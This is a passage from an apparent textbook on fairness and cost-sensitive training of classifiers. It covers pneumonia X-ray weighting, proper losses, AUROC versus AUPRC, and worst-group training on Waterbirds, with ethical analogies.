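Singh and Castillo accounted for how bad each kind of error is when they trained their prison models. If a model outputs a probability, its designer can instead train it without weighting the errors and account for their severity when using the output. Suppose a hospital wants a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and its doctors judge that missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital could multiply the loss on pneumonia cases by 99 during training, or train the model normally and flag X-rays at a much lower probability than it would if both errors were equally bad.

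*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods on chest X-rays and ordinary photographs. Weighting during training gave worse results on average in every setting tested, even when measured by the weighted loss itself.

### Applying the costs afterwards

The bank's rule for loans, the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of both costs, gives the threshold here too. The hospital should flag an X-ray if its probability $q$ of showing pneumonia satisfies

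$$q>\frac{1}{1+99}=0.01$$

A threshold of 0.01 means accepting up to 99 false alarms for each case found.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule needs reliable probabilities only near the threshold. If a model gives a risk of 60% to X-rays whose true risk is 90%, the hospital still flags them. But the model must distinguish a risk of 0.5% from one of 2%, which is hard to check for a rare disease.

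To get such probabilities, designers use a proper loss function, meaning one whose expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability. If no other report does equally well, the loss is strictly proper. Cross-entropy is an example. If the true probability is $q$ and the model reports $p$, the expected loss is

$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The slope of the expected log loss with respect to $p$ is $-q/p+(1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero only at $p=q$. Squared error is also strictly proper, but absolute error isn't. For an X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia, the expected absolute error is $0.1(1-p)+0.9p=0.1+0.8p$, which is lowest when the reported probability is zero.

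Even a proper loss implies assumptions about costs. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains an old result that squared error averages the cost of a model's decisions over all possible cost ratios. Cross-entropy does the same but gives more weight to extreme ratios, such as 99 to 1. A model that learned the true probabilities would minimise both, so the choice between them matters only for imperfect models.

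### What weighting does to the output

If the designer multiplies the loss on pneumonia cases by $w$, the expected loss becomes $-wq\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$. Setting its slope to zero gives

$$p=\frac{wq}{wq+1-q}$$

With $w=99$, a true probability of 0.10 becomes $9.9/(9.9+0.9)$, or about 0.92.

| True probability of pneumonia | Best output under the weighted loss |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 |
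| 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 |

The weighted outputs put the X-rays in the same order as the true probabilities of pneumonia, though they are no longer probabilities of pneumonia themselves. A cut-off of 0.5 on the weighted output flags the same X-rays as a cut-off of 0.01 on the true probability. If training found the best possible model with or without the weighting, the hospital would make the same decisions using these cut-offs.

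Mistaking weighted outputs for probabilities can do harm. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues trained logistic regressions to predict whether ovarian tumours were malignant, using records of 3,369 women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour (*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, 2022). They trained some models on the original records and others on versions altered to contain equal numbers of malignant and benign cases. The alterations, which work much like weights, left the AUC at about 0.79 to 0.80 but made the models greatly overestimate risk.

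With a cut-off of 0.5, the model trained on the original records found only 31% of the malignant tumours. Lowering the cut-off to 0.192, the share of malignant cases in the training data, raised detection to around 70%. Rebalancing the data, which people often do when detection is this low, raised it by about as much.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts a penalty for false ones:

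$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{1}{N}\left(TP-\frac{t}{1-t}\,FP\right)$$

Here $t$ is the threshold, $N$ the number of patients, and $TP$ and $FP$ the numbers of true and false positives. With thresholds of 0.3 or more, the rebalanced models had a negative net benefit, so treating nobody would have been better. We can see why from the formula for weighted outputs. Raising the share of malignant cases from 19.2% to 50% is like using a weight of 4.2, which turns a true risk of about 9% into an output of 0.3. A doctor who meant to refer patients at a 30% risk would therefore refer them at about 9%.

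### Choosing and learning

Weighting the loss and adjusting afterwards can lead to different decisions when a model learns imperfectly. Autor and colleagues analyse training as two tasks, learning which X-rays carry which risks and choosing what to output based on what the model has learned. They argue that weights produce the right choices but reduce how much the loss falls as the model learns more.

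Under the weighted loss, every true probability between 0.10 and 0.50 gives an output between 0.92 and 0.99, so telling these X-rays apart hardly changes the output. Suppose half of a set of X-rays have a 30% risk and half a 70% risk, and the model at first treats them all as having a 50% risk. Learning to separate them lowers the expected cross-entropy by about 12%, but the weighted loss by only 6%. Because training adjusts a network to reduce the loss, the smaller reduction provides a weaker training signal.

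This argument has a gap. A hospital with a threshold of 0.01 would flag both kinds of X-ray, so it has little need to distinguish them. Near the threshold, the effect is reversed. If the risks are 0.5% and 1.5% and the model starts by predicting 1% for everyone, separating them lowers ordinary cross-entropy by 2.4% and the weighted version by 5%. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting strengthens the reward at extreme probabilities and might work better when early learning is very easy. Explaining why weighting would harm the detection of a rare disease probably requires a further assumption, that networks learn coarse distinctions on the way to fine ones. This is plausible for images, but the experiments don't test it.

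### The experiments

For the X-rays, Autor and colleagues used 91,324 images from a public collection, each labelled with one of fourteen conditions or "no finding", and trained a 121-layer convolutional network. For the photographs, which came from the standard collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Both networks had already been trained on other images.

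In most settings, one class had 99 times the weight of every other class. The researchers trained each network five times with the weighted loss and five times with ordinary cross-entropy. For the networks trained with cross-entropy, they then multiplied each class's probability by its weight and rescaled the results to add up to one. If pneumonia had the larger weight, an X-ray with a 2% probability of pneumonia and a 98% probability of no finding would count as pneumonia, because $99\times0.02$ is more than 0.98.

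The table shows averages over the five runs. Classification utility counts each correct classification in proportion to the weight of its true class, so higher is better.

| Emphasised class | Weighted loss: weighted training | Weighted loss: adjusted afterwards | Utility: weighted training | Utility: adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pneumonia** | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| **Pneumothorax (collapsed lung)** | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
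| **Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart)** | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| **Infiltration (cloudy areas in the lung)** | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| **X-rays, rarer classes weighted more** | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| **Cat (CIFAR-10)** | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| **Maple tree (CIFAR-100)** | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

For pneumonia, adjusting after training lowered the weighted loss by 7% and raised utility by 5.8%. In every setting except infiltration, the worst run with this adjustment had a lower weighted loss than the best run with weighted training.

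The reduction in loss ranged from 1.4% for infiltration to 27.3% for cats. But the network already recognised cats almost perfectly, so the large reduction hardly affected utility. For infiltration and cardiomegaly, average utility didn't change. Patients are affected by the classification, so for them the case against weighting is weaker than the reductions in loss suggest.

Adjusting the probabilities is essential. Without this step, Autor and colleagues' unweighted pneumonia model did worse than the one trained with weights. A hospital that removes the weights and keeps the usual cut-off will therefore miss more of the cases it cares about most.

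### How far the result extends

These experiments cover two kinds of network and mostly one extreme ratio. Pneumonia made up only 0.3% of the training images, or roughly 190 X-rays, and the test set contained perhaps 55 cases, so a few difficult images could noticeably change the utility. In an earlier study of plain yes-or-no pneumonia detection, three of the same researchers found statistically significant but small effects in the same direction. The hospital in the opening example should expect results closer to those of the earlier study.

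The cause may be a few heavily weighted images rather than weak incentives. With a weight of 99, about 190 images account for nearly a quarter of the total weight in training, so their peculiarities could mislead the network. Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical result, that unweighted estimates are more precise when all observations are equally noisy. They object that, if this were the explanation, the unadjusted probabilities should also give good results. This objection isn't convincing, because even a precise probability estimate needs adjusting to suit a 99-to-1 cost ratio. The practical advice is the same whichever explanation is right.

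Earlier work on deep networks found that weights in the loss function can lose their effect during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights changed the classifications early in training, but the effect disappeared after enough passes through the data. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it no longer has to trade one error against another. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained this mathematically.

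Two common techniques partly restored the effect of weighting: a penalty on large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network. The X-ray network used batch normalisation and gave its best pneumonia results within ten passes, which may be why weighting still mattered there. Byrd and Lipton's finding is a problem for anyone who regards the weight as a statement of values, because a team could write "99" into its code, but the ratio the finished network reflects would depend on how long they trained it and on settings that nobody chose for ethical reasons.

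Weighting is easier to justify when the model family is too simple for the pattern. In *Weighting-Based Strategies for Classification*, Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2026) proved that with enough data and a flexible enough model, weighting changes only where the threshold should be. They then tested decision trees limited to a few successive splits. When a small, isolated set of cases had a high risk, ordinary training often missed it because separating so few cases barely reduced the total error, whereas weighting increased those cases' contribution to the error enough for training to find them.

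The same happened with real credit card records, of which only 0.2% were positive. Weighting improved forests of very shallow trees but made almost no difference to fully grown ones. A hospital that needs a short checklist might therefore benefit from weights, while one using a large network probably wouldn't. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), which studies retraining only a network's last layer, shows that weighting helps when the classes are mildly separated and hurts when they are far apart.

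### Who decides how bad a miss is

Suppose a company sells the pneumonia model to many hospitals. If social values enter classifiers mainly through the weights given to different errors, as Karaca holds, a company that trains with a weight of 99 on missed cases has made the main value judgement for all its customers. If it supplies calibrated probabilities instead, each hospital can set its own threshold. A hospital where a false alarm leads to a risky follow-up procedure might treat a missed case as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which means a threshold of 0.05.

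The hospital could apply the same ratio to the weighted model, but only with a cut-off of 0.84. To calculate that, it would have to know the weight and reverse the formula:

$$q=\frac{p}{p+w(1-p)}$$

Reversing the formula doesn't recover any distinctions that the model failed to learn.

Hospitals also differ in how common the disease is. Suppose 1% of patients had pneumonia where the company trained the model, but 10% do at another hospital, and the disease looks the same on X-rays in both places. The odds of pneumonia for any given X-ray are then 11 times higher at the second hospital. An X-ray with a score of 0.001 has a risk of about 1.1% there, and the hospital should flag it. A hospital with calibrated probabilities can make this correction itself, so leaving the costs out of training helps with robustness as well as responsibility.

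Local control has drawbacks. Two patients with identical X-rays could get different treatment because their hospitals weigh errors differently, and a regulator might reasonably prefer one public standard. Local control also doesn't guarantee that doctors or patients choose the threshold. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a paper on radiology, observes that business concerns often guide that choice.

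Some hospitals may not examine the choice at all. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes a committee at UW Health, an American health system, that reviews clinical models. The committee doesn't necessarily oversee AI in an approved medical device if the health system can't modify the model and its performance is well characterised. This avoids duplicating work, but the hospital might then never discuss an error cost fixed during training, because nobody there can change it.

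The weights discussed so far apply to outcomes. Designers can also weight groups of people, as Amsterdam did when it reweighted by nationality (see the case of the city's welfare check).

### Picking the best model

A team that trains many versions of a model must also choose a measure for comparing them. It could use the AUC from the mortgage case, which medical papers often call the AUROC, or the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are ill, and recall is the share of ill patients whom the model flags. The curve shows how precision changes with recall as the threshold moves.

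Many researchers believe that the AUPRC is better for rare outcomes. *VAE-Inf* (2026), for example, warns that the abundant normal cases can dominate the AUROC and hide large improvements in finding the rare ones. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed the AUPRC was superior in such cases. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support. McDermott and colleagues argue that the claim is wrong in general, and prove that

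$$\text{AUROC}=1-\mathbb{E}\big[FPR(t)\big]$$

$$\text{AUPRC}=1-P(Y=0)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{FPR(t)}{P(S>t)}\right]$$

The averages are over thresholds $t$ set at the scores of randomly chosen ill patients, and $FPR(t)$ is the false positive rate at that threshold. The AUPRC divides this rate by the share of all patients who score above $t$. That share is small at high scores, so mistakes there count for more.

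For example, a model might rank ten patients by risk and put the two ill patients second and sixth. The AUROC is then 0.69 and the AUPRC, calculated as average precision, is 0.42. Moving either ill patient up one place raises the AUROC to 0.75. The AUPRC rises to 0.67 if the second-placed patient moves up, but only to 0.45 if the sixth-placed patient does.

Suppose the patients at the top are old and those in the middle are young, because pneumonia is more common in old people. A team choosing by AUPRC would prefer the version that corrects the mistake among the old. McDermott and colleagues prove more generally that as the base rate in one group approaches zero, the correction that most improves AUPRC will almost certainly be in the other group. The proof assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated for the group with the low base rate, which few real models are.

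In simulations where the base rate was 5% in one group and 1% in the other, selecting for AUPRC favoured the 5% group, and in one version it worsened the ranking of the 1% group. Selecting for AUROC improved the results for both groups about equally. The effect of AUPRC was milder on four real data sets, where base rates differed less between groups. It grew with the difference in base rates, and the findings were mixed where the difference was smallest. The danger of favouring one group therefore seems real for diseases several times more common in that group, and minor otherwise.

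Comparing groups by AUPRC causes a separate problem, because precision depends on the base rate. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a study of bias in chest X-ray diagnosis, measures unfairness by the difference in AUPRC between groups. But *meval* (2025), which presents software for evaluating models on subgroups, warns that such comparisons aren't meaningful when base rates differ. If a model finds 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones in both groups, its precision is 30% in a group where 5% of people are ill and 7% in one where 1% are. The difference in AUPRC would suggest unfairness even though the error rates are equal.

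The AUROC avoids this problem, but it doesn't measure calibration, as the lending case showed, and it covers every threshold, including many that no hospital would use. McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUROC for screening, where misses are harmful, and prefer the AUPRC for tasks such as picking a few promising molecules for expensive drug tests.

A hospital that considers a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm can compare models by their net benefit at a threshold of 0.01, separately within each group. Suppose one model finds 28 cases with 1,500 false alarms, and another finds 25 of the same cases with 1,000. The first model raises about 167 more false alarms for each extra case it finds. The hospital accepts at most 99, so it should choose the second model, even though it misses more cases.

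## Images with misleading backgrounds: training for the average or for the worst-off group

A hospital that weights missed illnesses more heavily has to choose the weight before training starts. A designer concerned about a group of cases can instead train the model to do as well as possible on whichever group it performs worst on. This model can differ greatly from one trained on average loss. Researchers have often studied the difference on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures.

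### A shortcut that works 95% of the time

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a picture of open water or forest. A model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the numbers in each group:

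| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbirds** | 3,498 | 184 |
| **Waterbirds** | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background gets 4,555 of these 4,795 images right, or 95%. It misclassifies all 56 waterbirds on land, but they make up only 1.2% of the images, so the average loss barely reflects them. Backgrounds are also easy to learn, since they fill much of the picture and have simple features. In the test images, half of the birds of each kind appear on each background, so the same rule is right only half the time.

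The same problem arises with images of people, where mistakes can do harm. Sagawa and colleagues also trained models to recognise blond hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. A model could do well on average by treating "male" as evidence of dark hair.

### Two rankings of the same models

Suppose 95% of images have a matching background and 5% a mismatched one. One model relies mostly on the background and another mostly on the bird.

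| | Error, matching | Error, mismatched | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Background model** | 2% | 40% | 3.9% | 40% |
| **Bird model** | 6% | 10% | 6.2% | 10% |

The background model has the lower average loss, and the bird model has the lower worst-group loss. In 10,000 images, the bird model makes 150 fewer errors on mismatched backgrounds and 380 more on matching ones. A designer who thinks an error on a mismatched image is more than about 2.5 times as bad as one on a matching image should choose the bird model, even if they are minimising a weighted average rather than worst-group loss.

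### Training for the worst group

Worst-group training looks for the function that solves

$$\min_{f\in H}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $g$ is a group and $n_g$ is the number of training records in it. For each candidate $f$, the inner part finds the group with the highest average loss, and training picks the candidate for which that loss is lowest. The method is called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) because limiting the loss in every group also limits the average loss in any mixture of the groups. The bird model's error can't exceed 10% whatever share of future images has mismatched backgrounds, while the background model's could reach 40%.

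The algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$, and the weights add up to one. At each step it draws a group at random and then an example from that group. It multiplies the group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change, and then rescales all the weights so they add up to one again. It then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on that example, making a larger adjustment when the group's weight is larger. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.1 and 1.2. With $\eta=0.5$, one example from each would change the weights to about 0.37 and 0.63, ignoring any change in the model. Examples from the group with the higher loss would then have more effect on the model. The algorithm requires group labels for the training images, but the finished model can classify a new image without one.

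### Why the method needed strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues used a 50-layer network already trained on other images. With standard settings, it classified every training image correctly, including the waterbirds on land, whichever objective they used. Like the class weights in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the choice of objective can lose its effect once a network fits every training image. But on new images, the network trained on average loss got only 60% of the worst group right.

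*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can happen in a simulation. The model used the misleading feature for most cases and memorised the exceptions using random noise, which is useless for new cases.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore used stronger regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. They either raised the usual penalty on large parameters 10,000-fold or stopped training after one pass through the data. The table shows accuracy on the Waterbirds test images, with the average weighted by each group's share of the training data.

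| | Average: average-loss training | Average: group DRO | Worst group: average-loss training | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard settings** | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| **Strong penalty** | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| **One pass** | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Regularisation helped the worst group under group DRO and harmed it under average-loss training. With the strong penalty, the network couldn't fit every image, and it classified only 36% of the worst group's training images correctly under average-loss training, compared with 97.5% under group DRO. An engineer who treated the penalty as a purely technical setting could have made the model far worse for one group while average accuracy fell by less than two points.

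Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test performance. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant the designer chooses. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. A larger $C$ overcompensated, improving performance on small groups but worsening it on large ones.

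After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 63.7% for average-loss training, but its average accuracy was 3.5 points lower. Sagawa and colleagues emphasise that they chose the settings using validation images that were balanced in a way that ordinary data wouldn't be.

### Simpler methods that came close

A designer could also reweight the groups so that each counts equally. This reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, but it failed on a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" are a misleading clue. Worst-group accuracy there was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for average-loss training and 77.7% for group DRO. Equal weights don't guarantee equal performance, because some groups are harder to learn than others. Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex problems, such as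 logistic regression, some set of weights always gives the same solution as worst-group training, but such weights may not exist for neural networks.

Idrissi and colleagues used an even simpler method, discarding images until every group was the same size as the smallest. For Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for group DRO in the same study, and training was much faster. Over four data sets, worst-group accuracy averaged 78.8% with discarding and 80.5% with group DRO, and most of the difference came from the sentence task. Such good results from so little data suggest either that these tests are too easy or that the more elaborate methods waste much of their data.

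The same study found that how a team picks its final model matters at least as much as the training objective. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation images, even average-loss training reached 85.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. When they chose by average accuracy instead, every method lost between 10 and 24 points of worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four data sets, with group DRO losing 15. A team can therefore train for the worst group and then undo much of the benefit by choosing the model with the highest average accuracy.

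Worst-group accuracy also depends on which images are chosen from each group. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compared ways of choosing a small training set from Waterbirds. With the same number of images from each group, worst-group accuracy was 52.2% when the images were difficult and 64.0% when they were easy.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use group DRO mainly as a baseline for newer methods. Another common baseline is DFR, which trains a network normally and then retrains only its last layer on data with groups of equal size. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists Waterbirds worst-group accuracies of 91.6% for group DRO and 92.3% for DFR.

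Roder and Schweighofer report only 82.2% for group DRO, likely because they used ordinary validation accuracy, without group labels, to decide when to stop training. They also trained each method on the two matching groups alone, removing all 240 images with mismatched backgrounds.

| Worst-group accuracy | All four groups in training | Matching backgrounds only |
|---|---|---|
| **Average-loss training** | 74.9% | 33.4% |
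| **Group DRO** | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| **DFR** | 90.7% | 15.1% |

A worst-group objective can't protect a group that has no examples in the training data. In this situation both methods did worse than average-loss training.

Roder and Schweighofer's own method creates the missing examples. They marked the birds in 287 images by hand and trained a second network to separate birds from backgrounds. A program then filled the holes the birds left and pasted birds onto the backgrounds at random. Without training on any real mismatched images, the classifier classified about 92% of the worst-off group correctly.

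Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, also passed 90% without mismatched images in the classifier's training data. They pasted the same object onto many backgrounds, averaged the network's internal representations of those images, and trained the network to produce that average whatever the background. Both methods work well because the designer already knows that the background misleads the model, so they wouldn't help with a misleading feature that nobody had noticed.

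Large general-purpose models don't automatically avoid the problem. In Zaazou and Thomas's tests, CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learned to match images with text, classified about 51% of the worst group correctly without further training. When Roder and Schweighofer told Qwen3-VL, a 2025 model that can reason about images, to ignore the background, it reached 70.6%. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures don't show what the best current systems can do.

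### Which ethical ideas do the objectives resemble?

Minimising average loss resembles utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total welfare, whoever receives it. Minimising worst-group loss resembles the difference principle of the philosopher John Rawls, under which social and economic inequalities must benefit the worst-off members of society. Neither resemblance is close. A utilitarian would count harms rather than errors, and some errors do much more harm than others. Rawls was concerned with people's prospects under the main institutions of society, and the group with the highest error rate may not be badly off. For example, a mortgage model might be least accurate for wealthy people with irregular incomes.

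Minimizing worst-group loss can also require very large sacrifices. Suppose one model has an error rate of 2% in the large group and 10% in the small one, while another has 9.9% in both. Minimizing worst-group loss means choosing the second. In 10,000 cases from the earlier population, this choice causes about 750 extra errors in the large group and prevents, on average, half an error in the small one. Few people would accept that exchange. Prioritarianism, the philosophical view that gives extra but limited weight to the worst off, avoids this result, but somebody has to choose the weight.

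Another objection, known as levelling down, is that equality can be achieved by making some people worse off and nobody better off. It applies most directly to designers who penalise the gap between groups. If the penalty is more than 0.95 points per point of gap, a designer would prefer a model with errors of 10% in both groups to the bird model, which has errors of 6% and 10%. *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) gives an example from practice, in which logistic regressions trained on employment data with a fairness penalty had higher losses for both men and women than other available models.

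Tanji and colleagues point out that minimising average loss or worst-group loss avoids this waste. Worst-group loss needs a sensible tie-breaking rule to do so, because it treats errors of 6% and 10% the same as 10% and 10%. But harming the better-served group never improves worst-group loss unless it helps the other group.

### Who chooses the groups?

The designer decides which groups can count as the worst off. A group of 500 people with a 10% error rate may include 50 people for whom the model is always wrong, and worst-group training won't prioritize them unless someone has defined them as a group. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*, note that vulnerable groups may depend on unknown combinations of characteristics, and that defining every combination by hand requires arbitrary cut-offs and produces many tiny groups.

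Training for the worst-off group can help even when the groups used in training don't exactly match the groups being evaluated. In one experiment on the celebrity photographs, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four characteristics such as glasses and smiling. Combined with hair colour, these made 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used gender and 37.8% with average-loss training. But lipstick is closely related to gender in these photographs, so the result is only weak evidence that the method would help groups nobody has thought of.

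Label errors can also distort worst-group training. Suppose annotators mislabelled 10% of the birds in the small group and none in the large one. A model that classified every bird correctly would then appear to have a 10% error rate in the small group. To reduce that figure, worst-group training could make the model fit the wrong labels, even if this caused real errors in the large group. Group membership can be unclear too, since some backgrounds contain both land and water.

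### More weight or more data may not help

Group DRO relies on the assumption that a model will improve on a group if that group's examples get more weight in training. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested a similar assumption, that a model will improve on a group if that group makes up more of the training data. They further trained existing models on datasets of a fixed size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in eleven steps.

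The effect varied greatly. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for old patients whether all or none of the new images were of them. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its further training had included no images from that source. A larger share of the new images did not reliably help groups that had been rare in the original data or on which the model had done badly.

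Alloula and colleagues propose that the balance of groups in the training data matters when the model's internal representations separate those groups. If the representations of old and young patients with the same diagnosis overlap almost completely, the model learns nearly as much about old patients from examples of young ones as from examples of old ones. They proved a version of this for models in which only the last layer changes during training. The hypothesis also matched their experiments fairly well, though their evidence that separation causes the effect is preliminary. Before collecting more data from a group, a designer could use the hypothesis to check whether the data is likely to help.

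Limited data can also distort a compromise that the designer has chosen carefully. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study two groups that must share one linear model. The designer minimises

$$\lambda\,R_r(f)+(1-\lambda)\,R_b(f)$$

where $R_r$ and $R_b$ are the expected errors in the red and blue groups. If 90% of people are red, $\lambda=0.9$ gives every person equal weight and $\lambda=0.5$ gives each group equal weight. Varying $\lambda$ usually traces out the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of models that are Pareto optimal for these two aims.

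But a designer with a finite sample can only estimate the ideal model for a given $\lambda$, and estimation error affects the groups unequally. Suppose the ideal model for $\lambda=0.5$ has an error of 10 on the red group and 12 on the blue group, while the estimated model has errors of 9.8 and 13. The weighted loss rises only from 11 to 11.4, but the blue group does worse and the red group does better, so the designer has in effect adopted a different compromise from the one intended.

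Fallah and colleagues also find that the designer should usually collect more data from a group that has more weight in the objective and more varied characteristics. If the groups differ greatly in how their characteristics predict the outcome, and the designer doesn't already know how those characteristics are distributed, roughly equal samples are better. These results come from simplified models, although the same kinds of distortion appeared in an extension to logistic regression.

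### Training without group labels

Designers often don't know which group each person belongs to, and collecting that information may be illegal or intrusive. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues proposed a way to protect every group above a minimum size without identifying the groups. They were also concerned that disparities could grow over time. If a speech recogniser works badly for people with certain accents, some of them will stop using it, and average-loss training will then give those who remain even less weight.

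A simpler, related objective is to minimise the average loss on the 5% of training examples with the highest losses. No group that makes up at least 5% of the data can have a higher average loss than those examples, so reducing this average limits the average loss of every such group. Hashimoto and colleagues' objective ignores losses below a cut-off and penalises the squares of the amounts above it.

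Training for the hardest 5% of examples is too pessimistic, because those examples may not belong to any real group. In 1,000 images, the background model makes 39 errors and the bird model makes 62. If we count only errors, the background model is wrong on about 78% of its hardest 50 images and the bird model on about 100%. The background model therefore scores better on this objective, as it does on average error. With cross-entropy, the bird model could score better if the background model were much more confident in its mistakes. Mislabelled examples also tend to have high losses, so the method can concentrate on them.

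Another approach, Just Train Twice (JTT), trains a model briefly, then trains again with the examples it got wrong repeated many times. This relies on the early mistakes being mostly exceptions to the shortcut. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that JTT's worst-group accuracy was 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on the celebrity photographs, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. JTT still used group labels to choose its settings. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) therefore lists it with methods that need labelled validation data, separately from those that use no group labels at all.

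Li and colleagues train a model to find groups from people's characteristics while it learns to predict. Their neural version minimises $(1-\alpha)$ times the average loss plus $\alpha$ times the worst group's loss, and they found that values of $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.1 gave a good balance. But the choice within that range can change which model is selected. If we weight the errors of the two bird classifiers in the same way, the background model has the lower total at $\alpha=0.05$ and the bird model has the lower total at $\alpha=0.1$, with the switch at about 0.07.

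### Images altered on purpose

An opponent who can change an image slightly poses a different kind of worst case. Adversarial training prepares for such changes by solving

$$\min_{f\in H}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)$$

The set $\Delta$ contains the permitted changes, such as altering each pixel by at most 3%. For each training image, the program searches for a permitted change that makes the loss as large as possible, then trains the model on the altered image.

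This protection usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose a model can identify a bird correctly 90% of the time from its outline, which an opponent can't alter, or 98% of the time from faint textures, which an opponent can always make misleading. Using the textures gives a 2% error on ordinary images and a 100% error on altered ones, while using the outline gives a 10% error on both. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Madry and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced a large network's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs from about 95% to 87%, and raised its accuracy on altered ones from almost nothing to about 46%.

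The formula takes the worst case for each image but still averages over images, so it doesn't protect classes that are hard to defend. Xu, Liu and colleagues showed this in *To Be Robust or to Be Fair* (2021). Their network, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, recognised 93% of ordinary cars and 67% of altered ones, but only 65% of ordinary cats and 17% of altered ones. The classes in CIFAR-10 are the same size, so class size can't explain the gap. Cats probably look so much like other animals that recognising them depends more on details an opponent can change. To protect every class, a designer would have to optimise for the worst class as well.

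### Does lower accuracy mean a real sacrifice?

People often describe results like these as a conflict between accuracy and fairness. The mathematical part is simple. If a designer considers only the models $H_C$ within $H$ that meet some fairness requirement, then

$$\min_{f\in H_C}L(f)\;\ge\;\min_{f\in H}L(f)$$

Narrowing the set of models to choose from can't improve the best one available, although it may leave one that is equally good. In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) accepts this but argues that a trade-off between two measures of a model doesn't necessarily mean the social values behind them conflict. Giving up some measured accuracy can even serve both values.

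Measured accuracy may not track what people care about. Suppose annotators wrongly label 20 of 100 harmless posts from one community as toxic. A model that reproduces their labels scores 100%, while one that correctly labels every post harmless scores 80%. A fairness requirement that favours the second model would reduce measured accuracy but increase real accuracy.

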